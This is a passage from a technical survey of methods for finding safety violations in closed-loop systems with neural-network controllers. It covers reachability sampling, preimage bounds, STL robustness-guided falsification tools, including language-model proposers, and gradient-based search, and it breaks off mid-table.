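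The ten-input sum shows how large the gain can be. The centre of the sampled outputs is about 5 and their variance is 10/12, so the gradient for every input is 2.4 × (sum − 5). With η = 1, a sample whose sum is 6 has 2.4 added to each input, and the projection then sets all ten inputs to 1. One step therefore raises the output from 6 to 10, whereas the highest output from a million plain random samples is typically only 8.9. Roughly a third of the samples have a sum above about 5.4 and also reach 10 in one step. Another third have all ten inputs set to 0, which gives an output of 0.

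This example suits the method unusually well because the gradient points to the right corner from everywhere. Lew and Pavone tested the method on linear systems with three or four state variables, where a single step covered significantly more of the true reachable volume than plain sampling. More steps brought diminishing returns. For a simulated spacecraft with 13 state variables, they chose 100 samples and one step. This was fast enough to use inside a path planner, which found a route around three obstacles in 875 milliseconds.

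One step doubles the number of simulations and also needs gradients, so a fair comparison would give plain sampling at least twice as many samples. The method also works only if the initial outputs vary. On the flat ten-input output from the last section, the gradients are almost always zero, and if every sample gives zero, Q_k does not exist.

Each moved sample is a concrete test, and if its state is unsafe, the tester has a counterexample. The method has no fixed target, so it cannot waste effort on an unreachable target. An overlap between the hull and the unsafe region can be enough to prove that a violation exists, but it does not give the tester an input that causes the violation.

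### Stepping towards a chosen state

Goyal and Duggirala (2020), in *NeuralExplorer*, developed a method that can search for such an input. The tester chooses a destination, which is a state to reach at a given time, and the method looks for an initial state that leads there. It relies on a quantity called sensitivity. If ξ(x, t) is the state that the closed loop reaches at time t from initial state x, the sensitivity to a change v in the initial state is

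Φ(x, v, t) = ξ(x + v, t) − ξ(x, t)

The inverse sensitivity is the change in the initial state that would move the later state by v. A neural network can learn it from forward simulations alone. If two simulations start at x and x′ and reach y and y′ at time t, then moving the later state by y′ − y requires moving the initial state by x′ − x. Each pair of simulations therefore provides a training example for every time step.

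To reach a destination, the method simulates one run, measures how far its state at time t is from the destination, and uses the network to compute a change to the initial state. The network's output is only approximate, so the method simulates the new run and repeats the process.

The closed loop from the last section halves its state at every step, so after three steps the state is one eighth of its initial value. Initial states must lie between −1 and 1. Suppose the destination is 0.1 and the first run starts at 0.4. The run ends at 0.05, so the final state has to increase by 0.05 and the initial state by eight times as much, to 0.8. If the destination were 0.2, the initial state would have to be 1.6, which is outside the permitted range. The search would stop at an initial state of 1, which gives a final state of 0.125.

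Goyal and Duggirala tested the method on 14 systems, two of which had neural network controllers. For one of these, a quadrotor with six state variables, the relative distance to the destination was between 0.10 and 0.67 after one correction and between 0.02 and 0.13 after five, depending on the destination. On some systems the search did not converge, probably because the network's error stayed roughly constant while the required changes became smaller.

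In *NExG*, Goyal, Dewaskar and Duggirala addressed this by training the network only on pairs of runs that start very close together and having it learn only the direction of the change. In the search, the scaling factor s is the fraction of the remaining distance that each step tries to cover, and the correction period p is the number of steps taken on the network's predictions before the next real simulation. If the inverse sensitivity were exact, the distance to the destination at each new simulation would be 1 − sp times the distance at the previous one.

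They prove a similar result for a network with limited errors. If the first run misses by a distance d, then after k corrections the distance is at most

(1 − spγ)^k × d + r/s

The term r/s comes from the network's absolute error and does not shrink as k grows, so the search may stop short of the destination. The factor γ equals 1 − ε × (η₂/η₁), where ε is the network's relative error. By time t, the closed loop multiplies the distance between any two runs by a factor between η₁ and η₂. If η₂ is ten times η₁, then γ is positive only when the relative error is below 10 per cent. In a chaotic system, η₂/η₁ can be so large that the guarantee fails.

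The theorem assumes that every initial state is allowed, but real tests restrict them. It also assumes that the network predicts both the length and the direction of the change, but the tested version learns only the direction. Even so, the formula for the exact case comes close to the measured results. On one benchmark with d = 0.43, s = 0.01 and p = 10, it predicts that the search will need 45 simulations to come within 0.004 of the destination, and the search took 52.

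The main evaluation covered 20 closed loops with neural network controllers and two to six state variables. All destinations were reachable, and each search could use up to 30 simulations. Averaged over 250 searches per benchmark, NExG used 4 to 17 simulations and ended with 0.3 to 3.9 per cent of the original distance remaining, while NeuralExplorer used 10 to 30 and ended with 4.3 to 22.5 per cent remaining. On a cruise control benchmark with a three-layer controller, NExG reduced the distance to 0.4 per cent of the original in 8 simulations, while NeuralExplorer still had 8 per cent left after 30.

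The search for a violation targets a random state in the unsafe region and stops as soon as a run enters the region anywhere. The table compares this with S-TaLiRo, a tool that searches for runs with low robustness. A positive average robustness means that at least some searches found no violation.

| Benchmark | S-TaLiRo simulations | Average robustness | NExG simulations | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
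| ARCH-1, 2 state variables | 12 | −0.01 | 3 | −0.01 |
| ARCH-8, 4 state variables | 76 | 0.005 | 22 | 0.005 |
| ARCH-9-I, 4 state variables | 88 | 0.01 | 5 | −0.005 |
| ARCH-9-II, 4 state variables | 95 | 0.031 | 3 | −0.016 |

These counts exclude the 440 simulations that NExG runs beforehand to train its network. On ARCH-9-II, NExG saves 92 simulations per search, so after five searches it has saved more simulations than the training used. A tester who wants to check a single specification once may do better without NExG, but the same network works for any unsafe region and still works when the engineers change the specification.

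When a destination is unreachable, the search uses up its budget and returns the closest run it found. One test on a system with two state variables used 200 destinations drawn from a rectangle around the estimated reachable set, and the search reached 137 of them. Most of the failed searches ended on the edge of the set of permitted initial states, which suggests that those destinations were unreachable, as in the example with a destination of 0.2. However, a search can also get stuck on the edge when another route to the destination exists.

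### Computing the preimage of an unsafe region

The preimage of an unsafe region is the set of all permitted inputs whose outputs fall in that region. For the throttle controller with a limit of 100 per cent, the preimage is the violating triangle, with corners at (10, 7), (10, 8) and (9.33, 8). Every point inside the triangle is a counterexample. Unlike a search, computing the exact preimage finds all the counterexamples or, if the preimage is empty, proves that none exist.

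For a ReLU network, the exact preimage of the unsafe outputs can be calculated one linear piece at a time. On each piece, the inputs that produce an unsafe output form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and the preimage is the union of these polytopes. *The inverse problem for neural networks* (2023) suggests then searching the preimage for an input that maximises some other objective. A tester could use this to find the most likely counterexample.

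The number of pieces makes exact calculation impractical for most controllers. *PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that an exact method took about 53 minutes on a parking network with two inputs and only 20 hidden neurons. PREMAP calculates bounds on the preimage instead. An under-approximation contains only inputs that lead to the target, so any point in it is a valid test. An over-approximation contains all such inputs and possibly others, so if it is empty, the target is unreachable.

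The straight lines that enclose a ReLU give both a set of inputs that are all violations and a set that contains every violation. In the throttle controller, the second unit's output is at least s + h − 12 and at most (s + h)/3. With the lower line, the command is at least 15s + 10h − 120. Every input for which this exceeds 100 is a violation, and in this case these inputs happen to form the exact triangle of violations. With the upper line, the command is at most 8.33s + 3.33h. The inputs for which this exceeds 100 form a larger triangle that contains the true one and has 5.4 times its area.

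PREMAP improves the bounds by splitting the input space or fixing whether a unit is active, as branch and bound does. Here, one split on the second unit makes the over-approximation exact too, because the controller is linear in each case.

On the parking network, PREMAP took about a second to find an under-approximation that covered 94.5 per cent of the preimage. It could also handle controllers with two layers of 64 or 256 neurons, which were too large for the exact method. However, it estimates the size of the preimage from random samples and uses that estimate to decide when to stop. If the violating inputs are extremely rare, the samples will probably contain none, in which case the estimate will be zero. Any inputs it lists are still certain to be violations, but the estimate no longer shows how many it has missed.

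### Learning the preimage from samples

Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, give up certainty to get results faster. Their method, RF-ProVe, runs the network on 20,000 uniformly random inputs and trains many small decision trees to predict which inputs lead to the target. Each tree divides the input space into boxes. If all the samples in a box lead to the target, the method draws more if needed to reach at least 1,379, and discards the box if any new sample does not lead to the target. Each accepted box has the same guarantee as a box on ε-ProVe's list, that at most 0.5 per cent of its inputs do not lead to the target.

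The table shows results for aircraft collision-avoidance networks and a formation-flying controller, both with a target of 90 per cent coverage. The target outputs were ordinary actions, not violations.

| Network | Method | Polytopes | Share of preimage covered | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Exact | 131 | 100% | 6,352 s |
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 12.8 s |
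| Collision avoidance | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.3 s |
| Formation flying | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 656 s |
| Formation flying | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 260 s |
| Formation flying | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 66 s |

RF-ProVe describes common behaviour compactly, but it has the same weakness as random sampling. If none of the 20,000 samples is a violation, the trees have no examples of violations to learn from. The chance that any of the samples lands in the violating corner of the ten-input sum is about 5 in a million, so finding no violations doesn't show that the target is unreachable.

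Marzari and colleagues prove a guarantee about how much of the preimage the boxes cover, but it requires far more samples than the 20,000 they used. At their tree depth, even a network with two inputs would need more than 1.4 million. They chose 20,000 because it worked well in practice, and measured the coverage with fresh random samples.

### Preimages of a closed loop

For a closed loop, the tester needs the states from which the controller will drive the system into the unsafe region. *Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (2023) gives the example of a robot in a room with an obstacle. The preimage of the obstacle contains the states from which the robot enters it at the next step. The preimage of that set contains the states two steps away, and so on back to the initial states. If an over-approximation of the last set in this sequence does not overlap the permitted initial states,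 the robot cannot hit the obstacle after that many steps. If they overlap, a violation may exist or the bounds may be too loose, so the tester has to simulate runs from the overlap to find out.

This calculation needs a model of the physical system, which is often a learned network. *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (2026) proves how the model's error affects the result. Suppose a throttle command above 100 is a violation and the model's predictions are never wrong by more than 3 points. Inputs with a predicted command above 103 are then certain to be violations. Inputs with a prediction of 97 or less cannot be violations, so a tester can skip them. Only inputs with predictions between 97 and 103 remain uncertain without a test. It is hard to establish an error bound that holds for every input, because a small average error on test data does not guarantee one.

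*Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) uses approximate preimages to improve a safety certificate, which is a second neural network that marks a set of states as safe. The certificate is valid if every marked state satisfies the specification and the controller always moves the system from one marked state to another. A counterexample is a marked state that breaks either condition.

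An earlier method for training certificates looked for states where the certificate fails by using gradient attacks, which explore only a small neighbourhood of each starting point. When the attack found nothing, the method ran a slow MILP check, which often found a counterexample elsewhere. Clement and colleagues use decision trees, as in RF-ProVe, to map the regions where the certificate fails. They draw states from all the regions, check each one exactly and train the certificate on the real counterexamples. The regions can include some valid states because the check removes them, but if the trees miss a region, it provides no training examples.

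The new method reduced certification time on every benchmark and generally produced larger certified regions. The final proof still comes from the MILP, which also returns any counterexample that the trees missed. Clement and colleagues then used a certificate on a small autonomous racing car to replace unsafe commands with ones from a simpler backup controller. The car completed its runs without a violation. The proof covers a learned model of the car under the backup controller, so it applies to the real car only if that model is accurate in the certified states.

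## Searching simulations for violations by minimising robustness

A specification for a closed loop often describes a whole run, for example that a car must stay below a certain speed for its first 20 seconds. Each simulation either satisfies or violates it. As long as every run passes, these verdicts cannot guide a search, because a car that almost reached the limit gets the same result as one that barely moved. Robustness, the signed margin introduced earlier, is smaller for the car that almost reached the limit. A search can therefore look for inputs that reduce the robustness, and any input that makes it negative is a counterexample. This requires only simulations, so the controller can be a neural network of any size and the physical model can be a black box.

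### Always, eventually and the rules for robustness

Before software can compute robustness, someone has to write the specification in a formal language. The usual choice is Signal Temporal Logic (STL), which describes how quantities may change over time. Its simplest statements compare a quantity with a limit at one moment, as in "speed ≤ 120". The word "always" requires a statement to hold at every moment of a given interval, and "eventually" requires it to hold at one moment or more. The robustness of a long specification follows from that of its parts:

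| Statement | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed ≤ 120 | 120 − speed |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | the larger of the two values |
| always A | the smallest value of A during the interval |
| eventually A | the largest value of A during the interval |

"If A then B" means the same as "not A, or B", so it needs no rule of its own. The quadcopter that must not fly above three metres with less than 30 per cent battery always has to satisfy "battery ≥ 30 or height ≤ 3", which gives

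robustness = min over time of max(battery − 30, 3 − height)

At 20 per cent battery and a height of 2.5 metres, the inner value is max(−10, 0.5) = 0.5. If the quadcopter climbs to 4 metres, the inner value falls to max(−10, −1) = −1, and that moment alone makes the whole run a violation.

The rules also work for nested statements. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, describe a yearly competition between falsification tools. One of its benchmarks is a neural network controller that moves a levitating magnet to a reference position. Whenever the magnet is outside a small tolerance, it must, within two seconds, begin a full second inside it. For a reference position of 2, the tolerance is 0.065. If e(t) is the tolerance minus the magnet's distance from the reference, the robustness at time t is

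max( e(t), max over t′ from t to t + 2 of [ min over t″ from t′ to t′ + 1 of e(t″) ] )

and the robustness of the run is the smallest such value between seconds 1 and 37.

*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) calls these min and max rules the most common version of robustness and treats a value of zero as inconclusive. A peak speed of 120 has zero robustness whether the requirement is "at most 120" or "below 120", but it violates only the second.

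### A near miss and a counterexample

Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, work through a benchmark in which a simulated car with an automatic gearbox starts from rest. The inputs are the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325, over 50 seconds. The specification is that the speed must always be at most 120 during the first 20 seconds, so

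robustness = 120 − highest speed in the first 20 seconds

Seven control points describe the throttle and three describe the brake. Each set is spaced evenly over the 50 seconds, and a smooth curve fills in the values between the points. One test input is therefore a list of ten numbers.

In one run, the throttle is 100 at the first three control points and 0 at the other four, and the brake stays at 0. The car reaches 119.6 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is +0.42. It passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the rule no longer applies. In another run, the throttle is 100 at all seven points. The car reaches 120.2 at 20 seconds, so the robustness is −0.21 and the run is a counterexample.

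The spacing of the control points explains the difference. The third throttle point is at 16.7 seconds and the fourth at 25, so in the first run the throttle is already falling when the car approaches the limit. The later throttle points and the last brake point have little or no effect on the first 20 seconds. About six of the ten numbers therefore matter, but a violation needs the four throttle values among them to be close to their maximum and the two brake values close to zero, a combination that random samples rarely reach.

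### Choosing which signals to test

A real throttle can change at any instant, so no optimiser can search every possible signal. Testers instead reduce each signal to a few numbers, usually by interpolating between control points or by holding each value constant until the next. With k constant segments and m input signals, each test consists of k × m numbers. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, note that using more segments approximates the true range of signals more closely but requires more data. In one benchmark from the competition, a driver's throttle and brake control the first of five cars in a line. Dividing each of these two signals into 20 segments gives a 40-dimensional search.

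Input signals described by only a few numbers are often enough to find a violation. *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input* (2018) bases its search on the observation that simple, coarse signals either violate typical specifications immediately or need only small changes to do so. The search can also choose the level of detail. Corso and colleagues describe a two-layer method in which simulated annealing chooses the length of the input sequence and an inner search finds the sequence of that length that minimises the objective. This helps when a violation depends on how quickly the input varies.

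A poor choice of input signals can exclude every violation. One of the gearbox rules requires the car to stay in first gear for at least 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Part-X, a tool that also estimates how probable violations are, found no violation in any trial with smoothly interpolated inputs, but found one in every trial when the inputs could jump every few seconds. This is probably because a sudden change in throttle or brake makes the gearbox shift twice in quick succession. But for the same rule applied to second gear, Part-X needed far fewer simulations with smooth inputs.

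The range of allowed input signals can also be too broad. The gearbox benchmark allows full throttle and full brake at the same time, so a search may return a violation that no sensible driver would cause. In one of the competition's two divisions, teams can choose their own signals, but they must not use knowledge of the solution to do so.

### Using the results of earlier runs

*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes the loop that most of these searches follow. The software proposes an input, simulates the system's response and computes the robustness. It stops if the robustness is negative or the simulation budget has run out. Otherwise it uses the inputs and robustness values so far to propose the next input.

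Simulated annealing uses very little of this history. *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems*, an early paper on the approach, describes it as a random walk over the inputs, guided by robustness. The walk needs only the current input and its robustness. It accepts a rise in robustness of Δ with probability e^(−Δ/T), as does the output-range search of Rojas and colleagues. If the walk is at the near miss and the next proposal has a robustness of 5, the rise is 4.58. The walk accepts this proposal 63 per cent of the time at an early temperature of T = 10, but only 1 per cent of the time at T = 1.

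The limits on the inputs make each step harder to choose. One solution that Corso and colleagues describe, called hit and run, draws a line through the current point in a random direction and picks a random point on the part of the line within the limits. This works badly at the near miss, where all ten numbers are at the end of their range. A random line through that corner enters the permitted range only if all ten changes point inwards or all ten point outwards, which has a 1 in 512 chance. A later version chooses a separate step length for each number, so the fourth throttle value can rise, which is the change needed here, even when the first three cannot.

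Bayesian optimisation uses the results of all earlier runs to choose the next input. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of any untested input and gives an uncertainty for each prediction. The uncertainty is small near earlier tests and large far from them. Suppose the prediction is 5 with a standard deviation of 1 for one input, and 12 with a standard deviation of 8 for another. A common rule subtracts two standard deviations from each prediction and picks the input with the lowest result. Here the results are 3 and −4, so the search simulates the second input. It then adds the new result to the model and chooses again. Each choice requires an optimisation, but this uses only the statistical model and needs no simulations.

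ConBO-LS, one of the tools in the competition, begins with 100 sampled inputs and then uses a model of this kind to choose the rest one at a time. It joins all the specifications for a system with "and", so each simulation helps the search for violations of several specifications. When it finds a violation of one, it drops that specification and continues with the others.

Gaussian processes become impractical with many inputs or many tests. Doubling the number of tests makes the standard calculation take about eight times as long. Corso and colleagues mention two remedies. One fits separate models to small promising regions and moves on when a region stops yielding better results. The other searches a random lower-dimensional part of the input space.

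### Signals on different scales

All these searches depend on the robustness value, which can hide the information they need. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car whose speed must be above 20 whenever its engine runs faster than 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). The robustness is

min over time of max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20)

The first term can be in the thousands, while the second is in the tens. At 1,500 rpm and a speed of 60, the value is max(2500, 40) = 2500. If the speed drops to 30, the value doesn't change, although the car is closer to breaking the rule. At a speed of 60, the second term has no effect until the engine is within 40 rpm of the threshold. Measuring engine speed in revolutions per hour would raise the threshold to 240,000 and make the imbalance 60 times as large, even though the car is the same. Researchers call this the scale problem. It also affects "and",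 where the smaller value determines the result and the larger one is ignored.

One fix is to rescale each signal to a similar range, but Corso and colleagues point out that a tester may not know the signals' ranges in advance.

Zhang and colleagues avoid comparing the two terms by treating the choice between them as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. In each round, the algorithm picks one part of the specification and tries to lower the robustness of that part alone. The reward is how far that robustness has fallen relative to its earlier values. A fall from 2,500 to 2,000 in the engine term counts the same as a fall from 40 to 32 in the speed term, since both are 20 per cent. The units no longer matter, but the method handles only two parts joined by "and" or "or" under an "always".

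ForeSee extends the idea to longer specifications. It computes a numerical robustness for one part and only a pass or fail for the others. In the car example, it can minimise either of these:

- 4000 − rpm, over the moments when the speed is 20 or less
- speed − 20, over the moments when the engine is above 4,000 rpm

A negative value of either measure means a violation, but one may guide the search much better than the other. The first gives useful values from the start because the car begins at rest, while the second has no moments to evaluate until the engine passes 4,000 rpm.

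ForeSee uses Monte Carlo tree search to find which part of the specification to measure, with each branch of the tree being a choice of part. At the end of a branch, ForeSee runs an optimiser called CMA-ES for ten generations. In each generation, CMA-ES draws a group of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and stretches the distribution towards the inputs with the lowest values. ForeSee runs more simulations on branches where the value falls quickly, but still returns to the others occasionally.

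### Searching a cheaper model first

If one simulation takes hours, running even a few hundred takes too long. Several tools therefore learn a surrogate model from some simulations, search that model, and simulate the real system only on the most promising inputs. A surrogate can predict a violation that does not occur in the real system. The tools differ mainly in what they search for and in what they do after a false prediction.

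ARIsTEO simulates the original system once and fits a simple formula to the result, which predicts each output from its own recent values and from earlier inputs. It then runs an ordinary robustness search on the formula and simulates the original system on the input the search finds. If that run does not violate the specification, ARIsTEO adds it to the data, refits the formula and searches again.

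FReaK also starts from one random simulation, but searches its surrogate more thoroughly. It fits a Koopman model, which adds variables computed from the state, such as squares and products, so that the motion becomes approximately linear. Software can calculate the reachable states of a linear model, and a MILP solver can then find the model's trajectory with the lowest robustness. That trajectory may not have the lowest robustness in the real system, because the surrogate may be inaccurate.

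One of FlexiFal's two methods trains a neural network to predict the state at any time from the initial state and the input segments. The tester can then search for an unsafe prediction using gradient attacks or neural network verification tools. If the prediction is false, the method keeps the network but adds a constraint that stops the tools from returning the same input again. Kundu and colleagues choose the network's size by trial and error, judging each candidate by how often it leads to a real counterexample.

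The second method trains a decision tree to predict robustness directly. Each leaf of the tree is a set of conditions, such as the first throttle value being above 90 and the first brake value below 10. The method picks a leaf with negative predicted robustness or, if there is none, the leaf whose prediction is closest to zero. It then simulates inputs that meet that leaf's conditions, adds the results to its data and retrains the tree if it has found no violation. A tree takes less computation to build than a network, and an engineer can read its conditions to see which inputs seem to cause violations.

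FalCAuN's surrogate is a finite-state machine, a list of states with rules for moving between them. For the gearbox car, the throttle can be 0, 50 or 100 and the brake 0 or 325, with a new choice every two seconds. Ten steps allow about 60 million input sequences, but the machine can be much smaller because many sequences lead to the same later behaviour. FalCAuN learns the machine by running chosen sequences on the simulator, then uses a standard checking algorithm to find a path that violates the specification. It can reuse the machine for other specifications.

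Because of its coarse steps, FalCAuN cannot find violations that need 35 per cent throttle or depend on events within a twentieth of a second. It can also report false violations. Suppose a car must eventually reach a target and does so briefly between two observations. The run satisfies the specification, but the observed values seem to violate it. For this reason, the competition's organisers could not confirm some of FalCAuN's results.

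### Choosing inputs while the run is in progress

The searches described so far fix the whole input before the simulation starts. Reinforcement learning instead trains a policy, a rule for choosing the next input from the current state. For instance, if the car is doing 80 after ten seconds, the policy sets the throttle for the next few seconds. Corso and colleagues note that such policies suit long runs and random environments because they don't need to represent the whole input sequence. But training can take many simulations and is sometimes unstable.

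The robustness of a finished run does not show which inputs helped to lower it. CRLFal, which entered the competition in 2026, addresses this by rewarding the policy, a neural network that chooses the next input, after every step. To set the reward, software examines the run so far and estimates how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. A second network learns to predict the total reward that will follow, and its predictions help to train the policy.

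In *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the learned policies did worse than the older methods on a specification in which every quantity is discrete, such as a gear number. One of the two algorithms also tended to choose extreme inputs, which did not violate two of the specifications. Extreme inputs are a good first guess when the danger is too much speed, but some faults occur only with a moderate input at the right moment.

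### Language models that propose inputs

An ordinary optimiser has no information that the first number in its list is a throttle setting, so its first proposal for the gearbox car is a guess. LLM-Falsifier, which Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues built, gives a language model the specification, the names and ranges of the inputs, and up to ten recent runs with their robustness. The model returns one new input, which the software then simulates. On the speed rule, a small open model proposed full throttle and no brake without data from any earlier runs, and this input violated the rule.

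Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues removed the signal names from the prompt to test how much they matter. With only numbered inputs and robustness values, one small model needed an average of 25 simulations to find a violation of the speed rule. Adding the specification and the names reduced this to 1.4. Part of the gain could come from memorisation, since the benchmark has been public for about a decade and the model's training data may have included discussions of it. The benefit might be smaller for a new system with cryptic signal names.

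The full prompt also includes the critical time, the moment that determines the robustness value. For the near miss, this is 20 seconds, when the speed was 119.6. The model can use this to add speed before that moment instead of changing the throttle at 40 seconds, which would not help.

For nested specifications, the software has to work inwards from the outermost condition to find the critical time. Suppose that, for every time up to 10 seconds, a signal x must be at least zero at some point between one and three seconds later. In one example, this requirement comes closest to failing at second 2, but the highest value of x in the window that follows, from second 3 to second 5, occurs at second 3. Lowering the signal at second 3 reduces the robustness from 0.6 to 0.54, so the critical time is second 3.

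GLLMPro, another tool of this kind, prompts GPT-5 for up to eight inputs at a time. Before simulation, a filter discards any that are out of range or repeat an earlier test. GPT-5 must also give a short reason for each proposal and identify the earlier test it builds on. Engineers can later use these links to see whether the search mostly explored new inputs or refined old ones.

LLM-Falsifier takes time to make each proposal. With its most capable model, it took about 82 seconds per step on the gearbox car, so it makes most sense when the simulator is slow.

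### Flat stretches and local minima

Some specifications give the search almost no slope to follow. In the gear rules, for example, the gear is always a whole number, so a small change in throttle usually leaves every gear shift as it was and the robustness stays at a fixed level, such as 0.5. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues ran LLM-Falsifier with three language models. None found a violation of the first-gear rule, and only the small open model found a violation of the fourth-gear rule, in a single trial. For one of the other two models, adding names and critical times to the prompt did not help with either rule, perhaps because the prompt lacked an explanation of how engine speed determines the gear.

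ATheNA deals with this by combining robustness with a score that an engineer writes by hand, and using the combined score to guide simulated annealing. For the same two gear rules, its developers gave robustness a weight of zero. Their score for first gear favours throttle values near 35, 0 and 50 at the first three control points, and heavy braking. They worked out this score by studying the model, which would be harder with a neural network controller because nobody has written down the rule it follows.

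A search can also settle at a local minimum, an input that seems better than all its neighbours although a violation exists elsewhere. Another rule for the gearbox car says that if the engine always stays below 3,000 rpm for 30 seconds, the speed must stay below 35 for the first four. Its robustness is

max(highest rpm in 30 seconds − 3000, 35 − highest speed in 4 seconds)

A violation requires both quick acceleration and a slow engine. Suppose one run reaches 2,999 rpm and a speed of 33, so its robustness is max(−1, 2) = 2. With slightly more throttle throughout, the car might reach 34, but at 3,050 rpm, which raises the robustness to 50. With slightly less throttle, it might reach only 32, which raises the robustness to 3. Since both changes increase the robustness, the search may have to raise the early throttle and lower the later throttle at the same time to reduce it.

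Simulated annealing can escape from such a point by temporarily accepting worse values. Other methods alternate between a wide search for promising regions and a local search within each one. These techniques improve the chance of finding a violation but do not guarantee finding one within a limited budget. Smoothed versions of min and max remove the sharp folds, which suits gradient methods, but the smoothed function can still have many local minima.

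### When the search finds nothing

If 1,500 independent random simulations find no violation, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 0.2 per cent of inputs cause one. A guided search that finds no violation in 1,500 simulations gives no such limit, because it chooses each input using earlier results and may have spent most of its simulations around one local minimum. If the search started with 100 independent random inputs, those alone would support a limit of about 3 per cent.

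If a search finds no violation but its lowest robustness value is close to zero, like the +0.42 of the near miss, that would still be a strong reason to look further. A lowest value of 50 is harder to interpret, because the system may be safe by a wide margin or the search may have stayed in the wrong region.

If a search finds no violation, the tester needs a further argument to treat that as evidence of safety, for example about how well the tests cover the input space. Corso and colleagues describe two measures of coverage: the size of the largest gap between tests, and how far the tests depart from an even spread. Even a small gap can contain a violation, though, and to rule that out the tester must also know how quickly the robustness can change.

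Suppose the ten inputs of the gearbox car are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and the robustness changes by at most 200 per unit of distance. A run with a robustness of 50 then rules out violations within a distance of 0.25. A ball of that radius has about 2.4 millionths of the volume of the input space, so covering the space would take at least 410,000 such runs. Runs that come closer to the limit each rule out a smaller region.

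For long runs, it may be more practical to measure coverage of the states the system visits, but full coverage may be impossible because many states are unreachable. Corso and colleagues describe a stopping rule that ends testing when new runs add almost no coverage. Meeting this rule shows that the current method has almost stopped reaching new states, but another method might still reach them. All these arguments apply only to the signals the tester allowed. For example, a proof covering every smooth throttle curve would not rule out a violation caused by a sudden jump.

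## Using gradients through the controller and the physical system

The searches in the last section use only one number from each simulation, the robustness, so a tester has to change the input and simulate again to find out whether the change lowers it. A tester who also knows how the closed loop responds to small changes can calculate a useful change to the whole input signal from a single simulation.

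Most falsification tools do not use gradients through the controller and the physical system. Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues attribute this to the complexity of simulation models and to the nested min and max rules, which make the robustness non-smooth and give it local minima. A gradient attack on the network alone is not enough, because it shows how to change only one command, and a closed-loop violation depends on how the physical system responds to many commands.

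Yaghoubi and Fainekos avoid the folds by keeping a target point fixed during each update. They take the critical time t*, when the run came closest to a violation, and the point z* in the unsafe region that was nearest to the state at that time. Software that computes robustness can return both. The robustness of any similar run is at most the distance between its state at time t* and z*, so moving that state towards z* lowers an upper bound on the robustness. The square of this distance has no folds, so it has a gradient everywhere.

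### Carrying the error back in time

The method repeats these steps:

1. Simulate the closed loop with the current input signal w, and find t* and z*.
2. Linearise the closed loop at many times along the run. At each time t this gives a matrix A(t), which describes how the state affects its own rate of change, and a matrix B(t), which describes how the input affects it.
3. Subtract z* from the state at t* to get the error.
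4. Carry the error backward from t* to the start of the run.
5. Use the result to change the input at every moment, and move any value that leaves its permitted range back to the nearest limit.
6. Simulate again. If the robustness fell, lengthen the step and continue from the new run. If it did not, try a shorter step.

The quantity that travels backward is called the co-state, λ. In symbols, steps 3 to 5 are:

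λ(t*) = x(t*) − z*

dλ/dt = −A(t)ᵀ λ(t)

new w(t) = clip(w(t) − h × B(t)ᵀ λ(t))

Here x is the state, h is the step length, ᵀ swaps the rows and columns of a matrix, and "clip" applies the input limits. λ(t) measures how a small change in the state at time t would change half the squared distance from z* at the critical time. Multiplying it by B(t)ᵀ gives the effect of a small change in the input, and the method then moves the input in the opposite direction to reduce the distance. If the tester may also choose the initial state, the method changes that state by −h × λ(0).

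A single backward calculation gives the gradient for every moment of the run. Changing one input value at a time would instead take 3,500 extra simulations for a 35-second run with a value every hundredth of a second. The method also needs no control points, because it changes the whole signal.

For example, suppose a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 is added to each new state of the closed loop that halves its state at every step. The state starts at 0 and must be below 0.19 at step 5. Without disturbances the final state is 0, so the error is −0.19. The last disturbance adds its full value to the final state, the one before it adds half its value, and so on. With h = 1, the calculated changes to the disturbances are therefore 0.19, 0.095, 0.048, 0.024 and 0.012, from last to first.

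The limit reduces the largest change to 0.1, and the new run ends at 0.163. A second update of the same kind raises this only to 0.168, because the error is smaller and the last two disturbances have reached their limits. A violation exists, since a disturbance of 0.1 at every step gives 0.194. If the step length doubles after each improvement, the search finds a violation after a few more updates.

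### The steam condenser

The main test in Yaghoubi and Fainekos's paper is a simulated steam condenser with five state variables. Its controller is a recurrent neural network, which keeps six values in memory from one step to the next, so its output depends on earlier inputs as well as current ones. The method treats these six values as part of the state. The specification does not include them, so their error at the critical time is zero, but the backward calculation still includes their effect on the pressure.

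The tester controls the steam flow, which may vary only between 3.99 and 4.01. The pressure must stay between 87 and 87.5 from second 30 to second 35. Since this band is 0.5 wide, the robustness cannot exceed 0.25.

A constant flow of 4 gives a robustness of 0.206. Gradient descent from that signal reduced it to 0.0003 but found no violation. Descent from constant flows of 3.99 and 4.01 also found no violation, reaching 0.0003 and 0.0002.

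Yaghoubi and Fainekos then combined descent with a wider search, either random sampling or simulated annealing. Descent began after 50 random samples in a row, or 30 annealing steps in a row, without an improvement. They ran each search 50 times, with a limit of 60 seconds per run.

| Search | Runs with a violation | Average lowest robustness | Average simulations | Average time |
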